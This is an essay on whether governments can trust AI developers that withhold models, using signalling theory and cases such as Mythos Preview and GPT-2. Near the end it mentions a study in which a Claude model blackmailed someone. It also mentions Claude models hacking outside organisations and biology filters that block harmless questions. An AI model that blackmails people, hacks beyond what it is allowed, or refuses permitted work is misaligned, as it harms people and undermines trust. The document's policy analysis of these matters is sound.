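# Whether an AI developer's safety reputation makes its restraint credible to governments

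## What a government has to believe when a developer holds back

In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not make it generally available. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), wide release was too risky because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself, so only a small group of partners would get it, for defensive work. Officials in several governments then had to decide how to interpret this decision.

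Governments could test the model themselves up to a point, but beyond that they had only Anthropic's word. How far anyone trusts a company's word depends on what they already think of the company. A developer's safety reputation is what others believe, based on its past conduct, about how it will behave when safety requires sacrifices. That reputation makes the developer credible only if a government believes it enough to act differently, for instance by inspecting the developer less closely than others or relying on the developer's own account of a model's dangers.

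A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, build the most capable ("frontier") models. Many of the limits on them are voluntary commitments, which are public promises about safety that no law enforces. Governments therefore often have to decide whether to believe a developer, and this question takes more than one form.

### Holding back, promising and accepting tests

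Restraint here means anything a developer refrains from doing, or submits to, for the sake of safety. Withholding a model is the plainest case, because it has already happened and outsiders can see at least part of it. It can also be partial and temporary, as when Anthropic held back Mythos from most customers for one spring. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners for Mythos Preview, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 further organisations with access. Less than three months later, the company released a model of the same class to the public with added safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

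A developer can also hold back earlier, before it has a product. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that over 100 staff were moving to safety work at the same time. A delay like this is harder for a government to interpret than a withheld product, because nobody outside the company knows what the schedule would otherwise have been.

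A developer can promise to stop, or to add safeguards, if some condition is met. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which ties the safeguards a model must have to the dangers it poses, is a promise of this kind. But Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the system card that its decision to hold back Mythos "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The company could therefore have reversed the decision the next day without breaking a promise.

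Anyone who makes a promise may later be tempted to break it. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) treats commitments as a way to overcome that temptation and lists reputation as one device for doing so, alongside delegation, contracts and hardware. A third party can enforce a contract, whereas a developer that has staked only its reputation risks losing only that reputation if it breaks its promise.

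Accepting mandated testing differs from both because the developer gives up part of the decision. Under mandated testing, the law requires a government or an approved outside body to test a model before or after release. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asks for American legislation along these lines in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists what it would contain: risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, independent tests with government power to block unsafe models, and evaluators inside each company with nearly the same access as employees. The legislation would also set safety thresholds and might make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI have also put forward less detailed proposals.

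Asking for such a law is very different from submitting to one. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to government organisations for testing, but it did so voluntarily and could refuse access next time.

### Danger, intention and ability

An official can rely on a developer's restraint only if the danger is real, the developer intends to hold back, and it is able to do so.

If the danger is not real, withholding the model protects nobody, and the developer may give up very little by doing it. Whether the danger is real is the part a government can best check for itself, if it has experts and access to the model. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, tested Mythos Preview and found it a "step up" on earlier models (Boak and O'Brien, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*, 2026). But a model can be a real advance even if one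 of the examples used to showcase it is weak. Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect a bug that Anthropic had presented as a frontier discovery, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* (2026).

A developer's record helps officials most in judging its intentions. They need to know whether it will keep holding back once a rival ships something similar or its investors lose patience, and no test of the model can settle that. How the developer acted in the past, when caution put it at a disadvantage, is about the best evidence available.

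A company may sincerely want to keep a model within a small group and still be unable to. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) described a handful of people in a private online forum who got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its restricted release. Fortune (2026) reported that they managed it partly because one of them was a third-party contractor. Nobody suggested that Anthropic wanted them to have access.

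A developer acting in good faith can also release a model it should have held back, because it has underestimated the model's capabilities. Anthropic admitted in the Mythos system card to oversights, found late in its evaluations, that had put it at risk of underestimating what its models could do.

A developer's record of good intentions helps an official judge whether it means to hold back, but it is only weak evidence of whether it can. A firm that cares about safety presumably spends more on security. But security audits, past breaches, and the results of attempted break-ins are better evidence of ability, and a well-meaning firm can do badly on all of them.

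A developer that holds back a model also can't stop others from building similar ones. Jack Clark, Anthropic's policy chief, said that Mythos was not a "special model". He expected other companies to have similar systems within months, and openly downloadable Chinese models to have the same capabilities a year to a year and a half after that. Unilateral restraint, in which one developer holds back without any assurance that its rivals will too, can keep one model out of the wrong hands but can only delay the general danger.

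### Reputation as a belief about type

In game theory, an actor's "type" is a hidden trait that others can only infer from what the actor does. An AI developer might be a careful type, which gives real weight to safety even when safety is expensive, or an opportunistic type, which holds back when that suits it. A developer's safety reputation is then the probability observers assign to its being careful.

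Bayes' rule gives the way that probability should move when the developer does something:

P(careful | holds back) = P(holds back | careful) × P(careful) ÷ P(holds back)

Suppose a government thinks a firm is equally likely to be careful or opportunistic. It expects a careful firm to hold back a dangerous model 90% of the time and an opportunistic one to do so 30% of the time. The chance that the firm is careful and holds back is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the chance that it is opportunistic and holds back is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so the overall chance of restraint is 0.60. If the firm does hold back, the government's estimate of the probability that it is careful rises from 0.5 to 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75.

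The numbers are invented. A second act of restraint on the same terms would raise the government's belief that the firm is careful from 0.75 to 0.9. If the firm instead released the next dangerous model, that belief would fall from 0.75 to 0.3, well below its level before the first act of restraint, because a careful firm releases such a model only one time in ten and an opportunistic firm seven times in ten.

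Restraint is informative here because sincere firms hold back 90% of the time and opportunists only 30%. If opportunists also held back 90% of the time, the government would learn nothing and its estimate would stay at 0.5. Game theorists call this pooling, because both types act alike. If opportunists never held back, a single act of restraint would show that the firm was not one of them, which is the extreme case of separating. The strength of the evidence depends on how unlikely the act would have been from an opportunist, regardless of how admirable it was.

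Doubt about the danger also leads to doubt about the firm. The 30% figure assumes that the model was dangerous and that the company could have sold it at a profit. If officials suspect that the model was ordinary, or that the company gained more from the publicity than it lost in sales, they should expect opportunists to "hold back" fairly often, which makes the act weaker evidence of the firm's sincerity.

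The same calculation can include the firm's ability to contain a model. If the government puts the chance that the firm is careful at 0.75, the chance that the firm will choose to withhold the next dangerous model is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3, which is coincidentally also 0.75. Before the first act of restraint, it was 0.60. If one withheld model in five leaks despite the firm's intentions, the chance that the next one stays contained is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60. Even complete certainty that the firm is careful would raise that only to 0.72. Further good behaviour could not raise it beyond that, but better security could raise it a lot.

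Real arguments about reputation are mostly about the percentages. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the newsletter writer thezvi recounts an exchange in which the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed reasons to doubt Anthropic, including its $500 billion in computing deals and its retreat from unilateral commitments to slow or stop. Amodei answered with costly choices, such as delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China, but conceded that one could suggest an ulterior motive for each. That concession bears on the 30%, the chance that an opportunist would have done the same.

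Two types of developer may also be too few. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (Thompson, 2026) argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively and even to challenge the US government. Such a firm is sincere and would count as careful in the calculation above, but a government could still have good reason not to defer to it.

Where do the percentages come from? Largely from what the act costs each type. Cheap talk is a statement that costs the speaker nothing, whether or not it is true, so both types will make it. A costly signal is an act that reveals a type because the other type would find it too expensive to copy. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, applies the idea to AI companies and concludes that declarations of ethical commitment cannot on their own signal ethical intent; they would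 have to go reliably with ethical behaviour. She also points out the trouble with the alternative, which is that expensive signals may be incompatible with competitive success. Researchers at CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, use a somewhat different definition, under which a signal is costly if the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price for backing down. They distinguish four ways of incurring the cost:

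- tying one's hands with a public commitment;
- sinking costs at the start, as in building test facilities;
- paying in instalments, as with continuing verification;
- paying up front for something that may earn its cost back, such as more interpretable models.

Under that scheme, the RSP is a hand-tying signal, and withholding a model is closest to an instalment cost, because the developer forgoes sales for as long as it withholds the model. Under either definition, a government can learn from the sacrifice only if it would have hurt an opportunistic developer more than a sincere one.

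### Who is judging, and what would count as belief

"The government" covers many bodies. In the United States it includes the White House, the Commerce Department (home of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI, which tests frontier models) and the Defense Department. In Britain, UK AISI does the testing, and in Brussels, the EU AI Office oversees general-purpose models under the AI Act. American states also write their own AI laws. Legislatures decide whether any testing becomes compulsory, and the public elects their members.

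These audiences want different things and begin with different beliefs about the developer. The Next Web reported that Anthropic briefed the Commerce Department and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA before the Mythos announcement, when its relations with the Pentagon had already collapsed over its refusal to let Claude be used for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. One department can see that refusal as principled while another sees it as a sign of unreliability. An official who initially gives the firm only a 0.2 probability of being "careful" and then sees the act of restraint in the example above ends at about 0.43, still thinking the firm is more likely opportunistic than careful.

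Some audiences ask for outside verification or laws rather than good character. In September 2026 members of the New York State Assembly (2026) called on all frontier laboratories to agree on a pacing framework that third parties could verify. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded to Amodei's November essay with "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." That month the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public.

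A government's actions are better evidence than its praise that it believes a developer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reported that the White House called its April meeting with Amodei "productive and constructive", but the White House, like a developer offering assurances, could say this whether or not it meant it. It would be better evidence if an agency skipped a test because the developer had already run it, or let the developer decide who may use a dangerous model. Repeating every test regardless, or overruling the developer's decisions about access, would suggest that the government does not believe the developer.

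A government's actions can show that it believes one of a developer's claims without showing that it believes the others. The administration wanted wider access to Mythos for itself, which suggests that it thought the capability was real but doesn't show what it thought of Anthropic's motives. When the company proposed raising the number of organisations with access to about 120, the White House objected, partly on security grounds, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). The White House seems to have believed in the danger without deferring much to the company that had warned of it.

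A government's inaction is even harder to interpret, because an agency may leave a developer alone out of trust or because it has no staff to send. The clearest evidence that reputation matters would be a government treating one developer more leniently than another with similar models because the first had a better safety record. Something close to the opposite happened in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls and OpenAI then had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it (Fortune, 2026). By that account, the officials based their decisions on what the models could do. Neither company's compliance showed whether it was committed to safety, since neither had much choice.

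There are three competing views on whether a government should believe a developer that holds back. The first is that a developer earns belief by repeatedly accepting losses for the sake of caution, which shows that its commitment to safety is real. The second is that such restraint is publicity, or a bid for rules that favour the developer, and that officials are right to discount it. The third is that the developer's character hardly matters, because no reputation can replace outside checks and laws that bind every developer.

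## The view that a costly record earns belief

The logic of this view comes from the economist Michael Spence's paper on hiring, *Job Market Signaling* (1973). An employer can't see how productive an applicant will be, and every applicant has a reason to claim to be productive. Spence showed that schooling can distinguish the more productive applicants, even if it teaches them nothing, as long as they find it easier to complete than the others do.

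In a simple version, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. A unit of schooling costs the less productive worker 1 and the more productive worker 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everybody else. The less productive worker would be left with only 0.5 after schooling, so he skips it and takes the wage of 1. The more productive worker would be left with 1.25, so he gets the schooling. Employers who treat schooling as a sign of ability are therefore right, and they keep doing so.

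In this case, a government takes the place of the employer, and withholding a model takes the place of earning a diploma. A developer that holds back loses C = 100 in sales and competitive ground. If the government believes a developer is careful, the developer gains G = 60 through lighter inspection, contracts or influence when officials write rules, whether or not the belief is true. A careful developer also values the harm it avoids at H = 80, while an opportunist values it at zero. The careful developer would therefore gain 140 by holding back, which exceeds the loss of 100, so it withholds the model. The opportunist would gain only 60, so it releases the model.

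Restraint separates the two types of firm when its cost, C, satisfies G < C < G + H, which in this example means a cost between 60 and 140. If holding back cost only 50, both firms would do it and the government would learn nothing. If it cost 150, neither firm would hold back.

The inequality also limits how much a government should reward restraint. The careful firm values the avoided harm at 80, which is 20 less than the cost of restraint, so if the government gives no credit for good records, even careful firms will release. But if belief were worth 120, say because it came with a large contract, opportunists would profit from holding back too. With these numbers, belief has to be worth more than 20 and less than 100 for only careful firms to hold back.

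H, the harm prevented by withholding a model, can shrink even if the firm's character stays the same. Once a rival has released an equally dangerous model, withholding one's own prevents much less harm. If H falls to 30, the careful firm would give up 100 for a benefit it values at 90, so it releases too. Officials therefore can't conclude that a developer never cared just because it released a model shortly after a competitor did.

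### Paying now and paying later

Spence's students pay for their signal before anyone hires them. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1997), calls this kind of signalling "sinking costs" and distinguishes it from "tying hands". A leader who mobilises troops sinks costs, because the money is gone whatever happens next. He ties his hands by making a public threat, which harms him only if he backs down and his own public punishes him for it.

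Delaying a release is mostly a sunk-cost signal, because the developer can't recover the lost sales if officials are unimpressed. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2021) later introduced a separate category, instalment costs, which fits a delay better.

A hand-tying pledge such as Anthropic's RSP may require no sacrifice for years. When its condition is met, the developer must either stop or face a penalty for breaking its word, perhaps through resignations, lost customers and bad press. The pledge's credibility depends on the size of that penalty. If a developer gains 100 from releasing a model and loses 30 from breaking its promise, an opportunist will promise now and release later. Anthropic has already rewritten its pledge once, in the third version of its RSP, which raises the question of how large the penalty is.

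In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, but this raises the risk of war, because a leader who can't back down may end up in a fight he would rather have avoided. Similarly, a developer that ties its hands may have to stop when stopping no longer helps, for instance because three competitors have already shipped. A careful firm might want an escape clause for that reason, but an opportunist would want the same clause.

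### The delay of Claude

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied this reasoning to AI developers in *Decoding Intentions* (October 2023), the CSET report that is the source of the four kinds of signal described earlier. They compared OpenAI with Anthropic and judged Anthropic more favorably.

OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023 with a system card, a long document describing the model's dangers and what the company had done about them. Researchers liked the card, but Imbrie and colleagues thought it had mostly failed as a broader signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the company had released ChatGPT a few months earlier and sent its rivals rushing to catch up. Anthropic had held back its first Claude model until another company released something similar. Imbrie and colleagues thought this showed a willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to have set off,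 and they classed the revenue Anthropic might have lost as an instalment cost.

Helen Toner worked at CSET and also sat on OpenAI's board. The New York Times reported that November that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had reprimanded her over the paper. He told colleagues that the paper was dangerous for OpenAI, particularly while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Toner defended it as academic work. The board dismissed Altman on 17 November, in a conflict about much more than the paper. Within days he had returned and Toner was leaving the board. She has since become the head of CSET, according to ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*.

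Altman's reaction is modest evidence for the signalling view. He would have had little reason to worry about a think-tank paper if he thought regulators didn't care which developer looked more careful. But this is evidence of what he believed about regulators, and he could have been wrong.

Amodei has said that Claude existed before ChatGPT and that Anthropic lost its lead in consumer AI by delaying Claude's release, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. In a 2024 profile, *Prisoner's dilemma*, he compared the decision to the game of that name, in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both end up worse off if both do. He complained that the market rewards companies that take risks and punishes those that behave responsibly.

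Outsiders can confirm that Anthropic restricted access to the first Claude. Vox reported in July 2023 that only users whom Anthropic approved had been able to use it, whereas anyone could use Claude 2. The size of the sacrifice is harder to establish. A firm's decision reveals its type only if judged by the loss it expected at the time, and in 2022 hardly anyone expected a chatbot to become one of the most popular products in the world. OpenAI itself released ChatGPT as a "research preview". The lead in consumer AI that Anthropic lost proved very valuable, but Anthropic may have thought it was giving up much less. A young company with few staff and limited computing power might also have waited for ordinary business reasons.

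OpenAI's own delays belong in the same comparison. In 2019 it withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, and released it in stages over the year. It has also said that it spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer after training it. That is the same kind of delay as Claude's, although OpenAI launched ChatGPT during it. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* credits the GPT-2 decision to OpenAI's policy team under Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and notes that Amodei led the research team that built the model. An official who gave OpenAI credit for GPT-2 was therefore partly crediting people who have since left the company.

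### The race to the top

Anthropic sees value in its restraint beyond the signal it sends to governments. It calls its strategy a "race to the top", in which a leading company shows that a responsible practice is feasible and competitive pressure then pushes the others to adopt it. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes Amodei on how this works in recruitment. When a candidate joins because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

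On this account, the company has to be at the frontier, because nobody feels pressure to copy a company that is behind. So Anthropic has to race on capability to lead on safety, and thezvi objects that this draws rivals into both races. He adds that a company could lead on safety from second place, and that candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to say they admire its practices. The blogger Dubach thinks the whole strategy depends on the claim that safety competition raises rivals' standards, and that this claim now conflicts with what Anthropic has become.

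The race to the top is in some tension with signalling. It succeeds when every firm copies the good practice, but once opportunists have copied it, the practice no longer separates them from careful firms. In the example, approval from recruits and customers raises G, and once G exceeds C, every firm holds back. This is a very good outcome for the public, but it leaves officials less able to tell which firm would still hold back if the approval stopped.

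In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to an employee's. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) recounts that within hours Altman promised OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right". Musk's post committed him to nothing. Altman's promise gave critics something specific to hold him to, and if OpenAI keeps it, the race to the top will have worked on a small scale. But a promise that a rival can match the same day is weak evidence of how committed a company is to safety. Officials would learn more from how much access each company actually gives, and thezvi reports that neither has provided fully employee-like access, partly because both have intellectual property to protect.

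Rivals also gain from believable restraint. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Miles Brundage points out that a competitor who knows others are taking precautions has less reason to cut corners to keep up. In the earlier example, G came only from the government. If one firm's restraint also makes restraint safer for the next, its total value is larger than any single firm would calculate.

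### Amodei's list of costly decisions

Amodei posted the fullest case for Anthropic's record on 21 October 2026, in a reply to Nathan Calvin. Anthropic was then under attack over a leaked draft of an AI safety bill, and Calvin had written that its response was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the matter. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, counts nine decisions in the reply, all from the previous year, that Amodei said had cost Anthropic commercially while making AI safer.

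The longest delay on the list was for Mythos. Amodei wrote that Anthropic first had models of this class in February and made them generally available only in June. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he added. In October Anthropic said that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits. By that rough measure, Anthropic led one competitor at one skill by about eight months, and it kept its models off the general market for half of that time. Officials found similar capabilities in GPT-5.6 that summer, so the delay may have used up most of Anthropic's lead over its American competitors.

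However, Anthropic wrote in a risk report that its staff used Mythos Preview heavily for coding, generating data and other work while the public had no access. According to Antena 3's *Şeful Anthropic neagă orice intenţie de a vedea omenirea renunţând la liberul*, the company also wrote in its share prospectus that each version of Claude directly speeds up the development of the next. If so, Anthropic gave up sales but kept what may be the model's most valuable use. Withholding the model then cost Anthropic less than the lost sales suggest, and if it cost little enough, an opportunist would have withheld it too.

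As a listed company, Anthropic now has to publish accounts, but these don't show what it would have sold without the delay. Other explanations for the delay include publicity, if the danger was overstated, and a shortage of computing power. Amodei has said that Anthropic planned for tenfold growth a year and that its revenue then more than tripled in one quarter, so it might have struggled to serve a large new model to everybody.

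A company's reason for not releasing a model can be unclear even when it takes no credit for holding back. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) discusses an internal model that scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic might be withholding the model because it suits only internal tasks, because it is too dangerous, or because releasing it would help competitors catch up. Only withholding it because of the danger would clearly show concern for others.

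The biology filters are much easier to check. Anthropic's models refuse many questions that might help someone build a biological weapon, but the filters also block many harmless ones. Amodei wrote that biologists joke about the filters and that competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. Cremieux complains in *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* that the filters on Fable 5 at its release blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. A complaint from an annoyed critic is better evidence than a statement from the company. Anyone can also put the same hundred biology questions to Claude, GPT and Gemini and count the refusals.

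Anthropic loses business every day as researchers switch to competitors because of its filters, so the filters are hard to see as a publicity stunt. But there are less flattering explanations. Anthropic may fear the lawsuits that would follow an attack planned with Claude, or may have built worse filters than it could have. Amodei says that months of work on the filters have not removed the false alarms. He also says that Anthropic has seen and blocked possible attempts at bioweapons misuse, which outsiders can't easily confirm.

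Anthropic lost political goodwill by supporting regulation. Amodei cited the company's role in SB 53, California's law on frontier AI safety, and said Anthropic had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*, had already reported that Anthropic's lobbying against a federal bar on state AI laws irked White House officials. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, recounts that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused the company of "regulatory capture" that October. Nvidia, whose chips AI developers depend on, used the same phrase, and its spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that such lobbying was "not a 'race to the top'".

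Anthropic's critics expressed this hostility in public, so nobody has to take the company's word for it. Governments can judge it unusually well because they caused some of it. The same is true of the clash with the Pentagon in February 2026, which Amodei said could have seriously damaged the company's future. But the accusation that made the lobbying damaging to Anthropic, that the company expects to profit from regulation, is also the main rival explanation for the lobbying. A firm with that expectation might accept some abuse from the White House in return for the regulation it wants.

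Amodei also said that Anthropic was the first frontier developer to refuse sales to companies under Chinese control, including those operating through third countries, and as far as he knew still the only one. The policy is public, but only Anthropic knows which customers it turned away and what they would have paid. It's also unclear how much such refusals show about caution with dangerous models, since a company could refuse Chinese customers out of patriotism or to keep rivals from training their own models on Claude's answers. Anthropic's support for chip export controls is similarly hard to interpret because the controls hamper its Chinese competitors, though supporting them did strain its relations with partners such as Nvidia. thezvi notes that OpenAI stopped supporting those controls.

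The rest of the list includes Amodei's June essay asking for government power to block model releases, the company's detailed safety reports, and a gift of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. The gift is probably the easiest of the nine items to price. It shows the company will give up money, but a generous company might still release a dangerous model under pressure.

### Adding up the record

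Officials should not treat the nine decisions as independent evidence that Anthropic is careful, because a single ulterior motive, such as wanting to be the supplier that cautious corporate customers choose, could explain several of them at once. Amodei also picked the list himself, from a year in which the company made many other decisions. In the earlier numerical example, a careful firm was three times as likely as an opportunist to hold back. If each of the nine decisions were evidence of that strength and they were independent, together they would multiply the odds that Anthropic is careful by 3⁹, or nearly 20,000, which would make officials more confident than they should be.

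Calvin had also made a list of nine items. Besides the computing deals and the retreat from unilateral commitments, he cited Anthropic's in-house chip team, its heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and Claude now "leading" 26% of the company's AI development tasks. He objected to a separate compliance framework with no binding provisions on models used internally, and to the remark "you can't do safety from second place". The leaked bill would have overridden significant parts of state law, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier lobbying.

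Amodei replied that the chips, the computing and the research were ordinary business and predated his call to slow down. He defended the changed commitments as necessary flexibility and conceded that the company could have handled other matters on the list better. Officials can accept his point about ordinary business, but it makes Anthropic harder to judge, because under the race-to-the-top strategy a careful developer builds the most capable models it can, just as an opportunist would. A government therefore can't use most of Anthropic's daily work to determine which kind of developer it is, and the evidence has to come from the fairly few occasions when safety and commercial advantage conflicted.

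thezvi, who is often critical of Anthropic, accepts that the decisions on Amodei's list were expensive and doesn't think any of them was a nefarious scheme. But he believes that in several cases other considerations forced the company's hand, in ways that weren't obvious to the public. If he's right, those cases should count for less however much they cost, because an opportunist in the same position would have done the same thing.

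CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that commercial actors may think about the costs of a signal differently from governments, and that not all signals are intentional. A four-month delay is very long for a developer whose lead lasts eight months, but it may look trivial to a defence official whose procurement programmes last a decade.

### Conduct that a firm did not choose as a signal

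Rosenstock's *Beneficence Signaling*, which introduced the worry about ethical declarations that are easy to make, contains a deeper objection to judging firms by lists like Amodei's. Companies don't decide which of their actions carry ethical information. Any visible action is a possible signal, and some of the best signals may be by-products of ordinary work. She suggests that how to make commitments credible may be the wrong question, and that it could be better to assess a company's trustworthiness apart from its promises.

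Rosenstock argues that some signals are harder to fake than others. A Thomson's gazelle that sees a predator jumps high into the air, which a slow gazelle can't do, so the jump is good evidence that the animal would be difficult to catch. Poisonous frogs warn predators with bright colours, but some harmless frogs have evolved the same colours. A cost can make a fakeable signal more reliable, as in Spence's model, but once observers reward the signal, everyone has a motive to produce it at the lowest possible cost. Rosenstock connects this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If governments began to reward delayed releases, developers could plan late launches and then announce them as delays.

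By this reasoning, the leaked bill may be more informative than Amodei's essays, since Anthropic prepared it for Congress and not to win public approval. The letter in which Anthropic told Congress that incidents of Claude hacking outside organisations were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" may also be more informative, because it is hard for a company to fake its description of its own accident before it has had time to polish its answer. Anthropic later walked that letter back. The delay in releasing Claude is also somewhat stronger evidence on this view. Few outsiders knew about the model in 2022, so impressing governments was probably not the main purpose.

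Admitting a mistake can itself be a signal. Rosenstock describes a model she built with Cailin O'Connor, in which players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate and can apologise after failing to. Cooperation can survive false apologies if apologising lowers a player's payoff or is hard to fake, but only if the same players keep meeting and some are willing to risk trusting first. Amodei's admission that Anthropic had mishandled some matters caused him a little embarrassment. Whether it is stronger evidence than that embarrassment suggests depends on what the company does the next time it has to explain an accident.

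Conduct that a company didn't intend as a signal also has weaknesses as evidence. A clumsy letter might reflect bad intentions or just a tired lawyer's mistake. Companies would also become more guarded once they knew that officials were judging them by their drafts. Officials also need a way to get the evidence. The public saw the draft bill because somebody leaked it, and learned that outsiders had got into Mythos because journalists found out. To get such evidence regularly, a government would need people inside the companies or a legal right to their records.

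## The view that restraint is publicity or a bid for favourable rules

People who hold this view think Amodei's list of costly decisions leaves out what Anthropic got in return. A developer that calls its own model too dangerous to release is also telling customers and investors that the model is extremely powerful, and newspapers will repeat the claim for free. If alarmed legislators then write strict rules, large developers like the one that gave the warning will find them easiest to follow. On this view, officials who reward this kind of restraint are rewarding publicity or helping a company shut out its competitors.

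The critics need only show that a company with no interest in safety would have had good reasons for the same restraint, not that anybody is lying.

### GPT-2 as the precedent

Critics often cite GPT-2, the text generator that OpenAI withheld in 2019. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, that was trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The company withheld the trained model, the dataset and the training code, and released a much smaller version with a technical paper. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate spam and phishing.

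OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that some researchers could already reproduce the model. It mainly hoped to gain time for discussion. Critics treat GPT-2 as part of Anthropic's history as well as OpenAI's because Amodei and Clark were among the seven people who signed the post.

Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported that academics in the field mostly thought GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to generate media hype. Howard disagreed about the model, because every layperson he had spoken to was amazed by it. He estimated that anybody with about $100,000 could train a copy, so withholding it would give the world a couple of months to prepare but wouldn't stop a foreign government that wanted to run a disinformation campaign. He didn't know whether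 OpenAI should release it.

OpenAI published larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November. By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. When it released the full model, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but admitted that it could not be aware of every threat. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. In a Cornell survey, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the August version. So by the autumn, withholding the full model gave people very little protection.

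The critics are right that the feared flood of fake text did not arrive in 2019. This doesn't show whether the danger was exaggerated or the delay helped, much less that OpenAI was insincere. A better argument for the critics is that OpenAI gave up so little that an opportunist could have done the same. Researchers at the time usually gave such models away, so OpenAI lost few if any sales by withholding this one. It lost some goodwill among academics but gained a lot of attention, and it ended the announcement by inviting people to apply for jobs.

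Other laboratories copied OpenAI's staged release. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence staged the release of its own text generator, Grover. Its chief executive, Oren Etzioni, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded OpenAI's intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Clark answered that the field would one day need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them if none existed. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) found that some researchers still recommended staged release four years later.

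Clark's reason is respectable, but a company that holds back a model partly to set a precedent may do so even when it thinks the model is probably harmless. For officials, its restraint is then weaker evidence that the model is dangerous, even if the company is sincere.

### The reception of Mythos Preview

Within days of the Mythos announcement in April 2026, the hosts of a technology and investing podcast discussed it under the heading "serious or marketing stunt?" (All-In, 2026). Chamath Palihapitiya, a venture investor and one of the hosts, called it "mostly theater", according to the transcript in StationLM's *Anthropic's $30B Ramp, Mythos Doomsday, OpenClaw Ankled, Iran War Ceasefire, Israel's Influence* (2026). He argued that OpenAI had done the same with GPT-2 while Amodei worked there, and that GPT-2 "was supposed to be the end of days".

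OpenAI's actual warning about GPT-2 was tentative and concerned spam and fake news. The comparison with Mythos is weaker still because the danger from GPT-2 depended on how people would use easily produced text, which nobody could check in advance. Anthropic said that Mythos had found flaws in particular pieces of software, and experts can check each one.

Sacks, on the same podcast, made a more careful version of the argument. He said Anthropic was very good at releasing products and at scaring people, and tended to do both at once. His favourite example was a study from the year before in which a Claude model blackmailed someone. He said Anthropic had prompted the model more than 200 times to get that result. He added that open models had since become as capable, and he didn't think anybody had seen one commit blackmail in real-world use.

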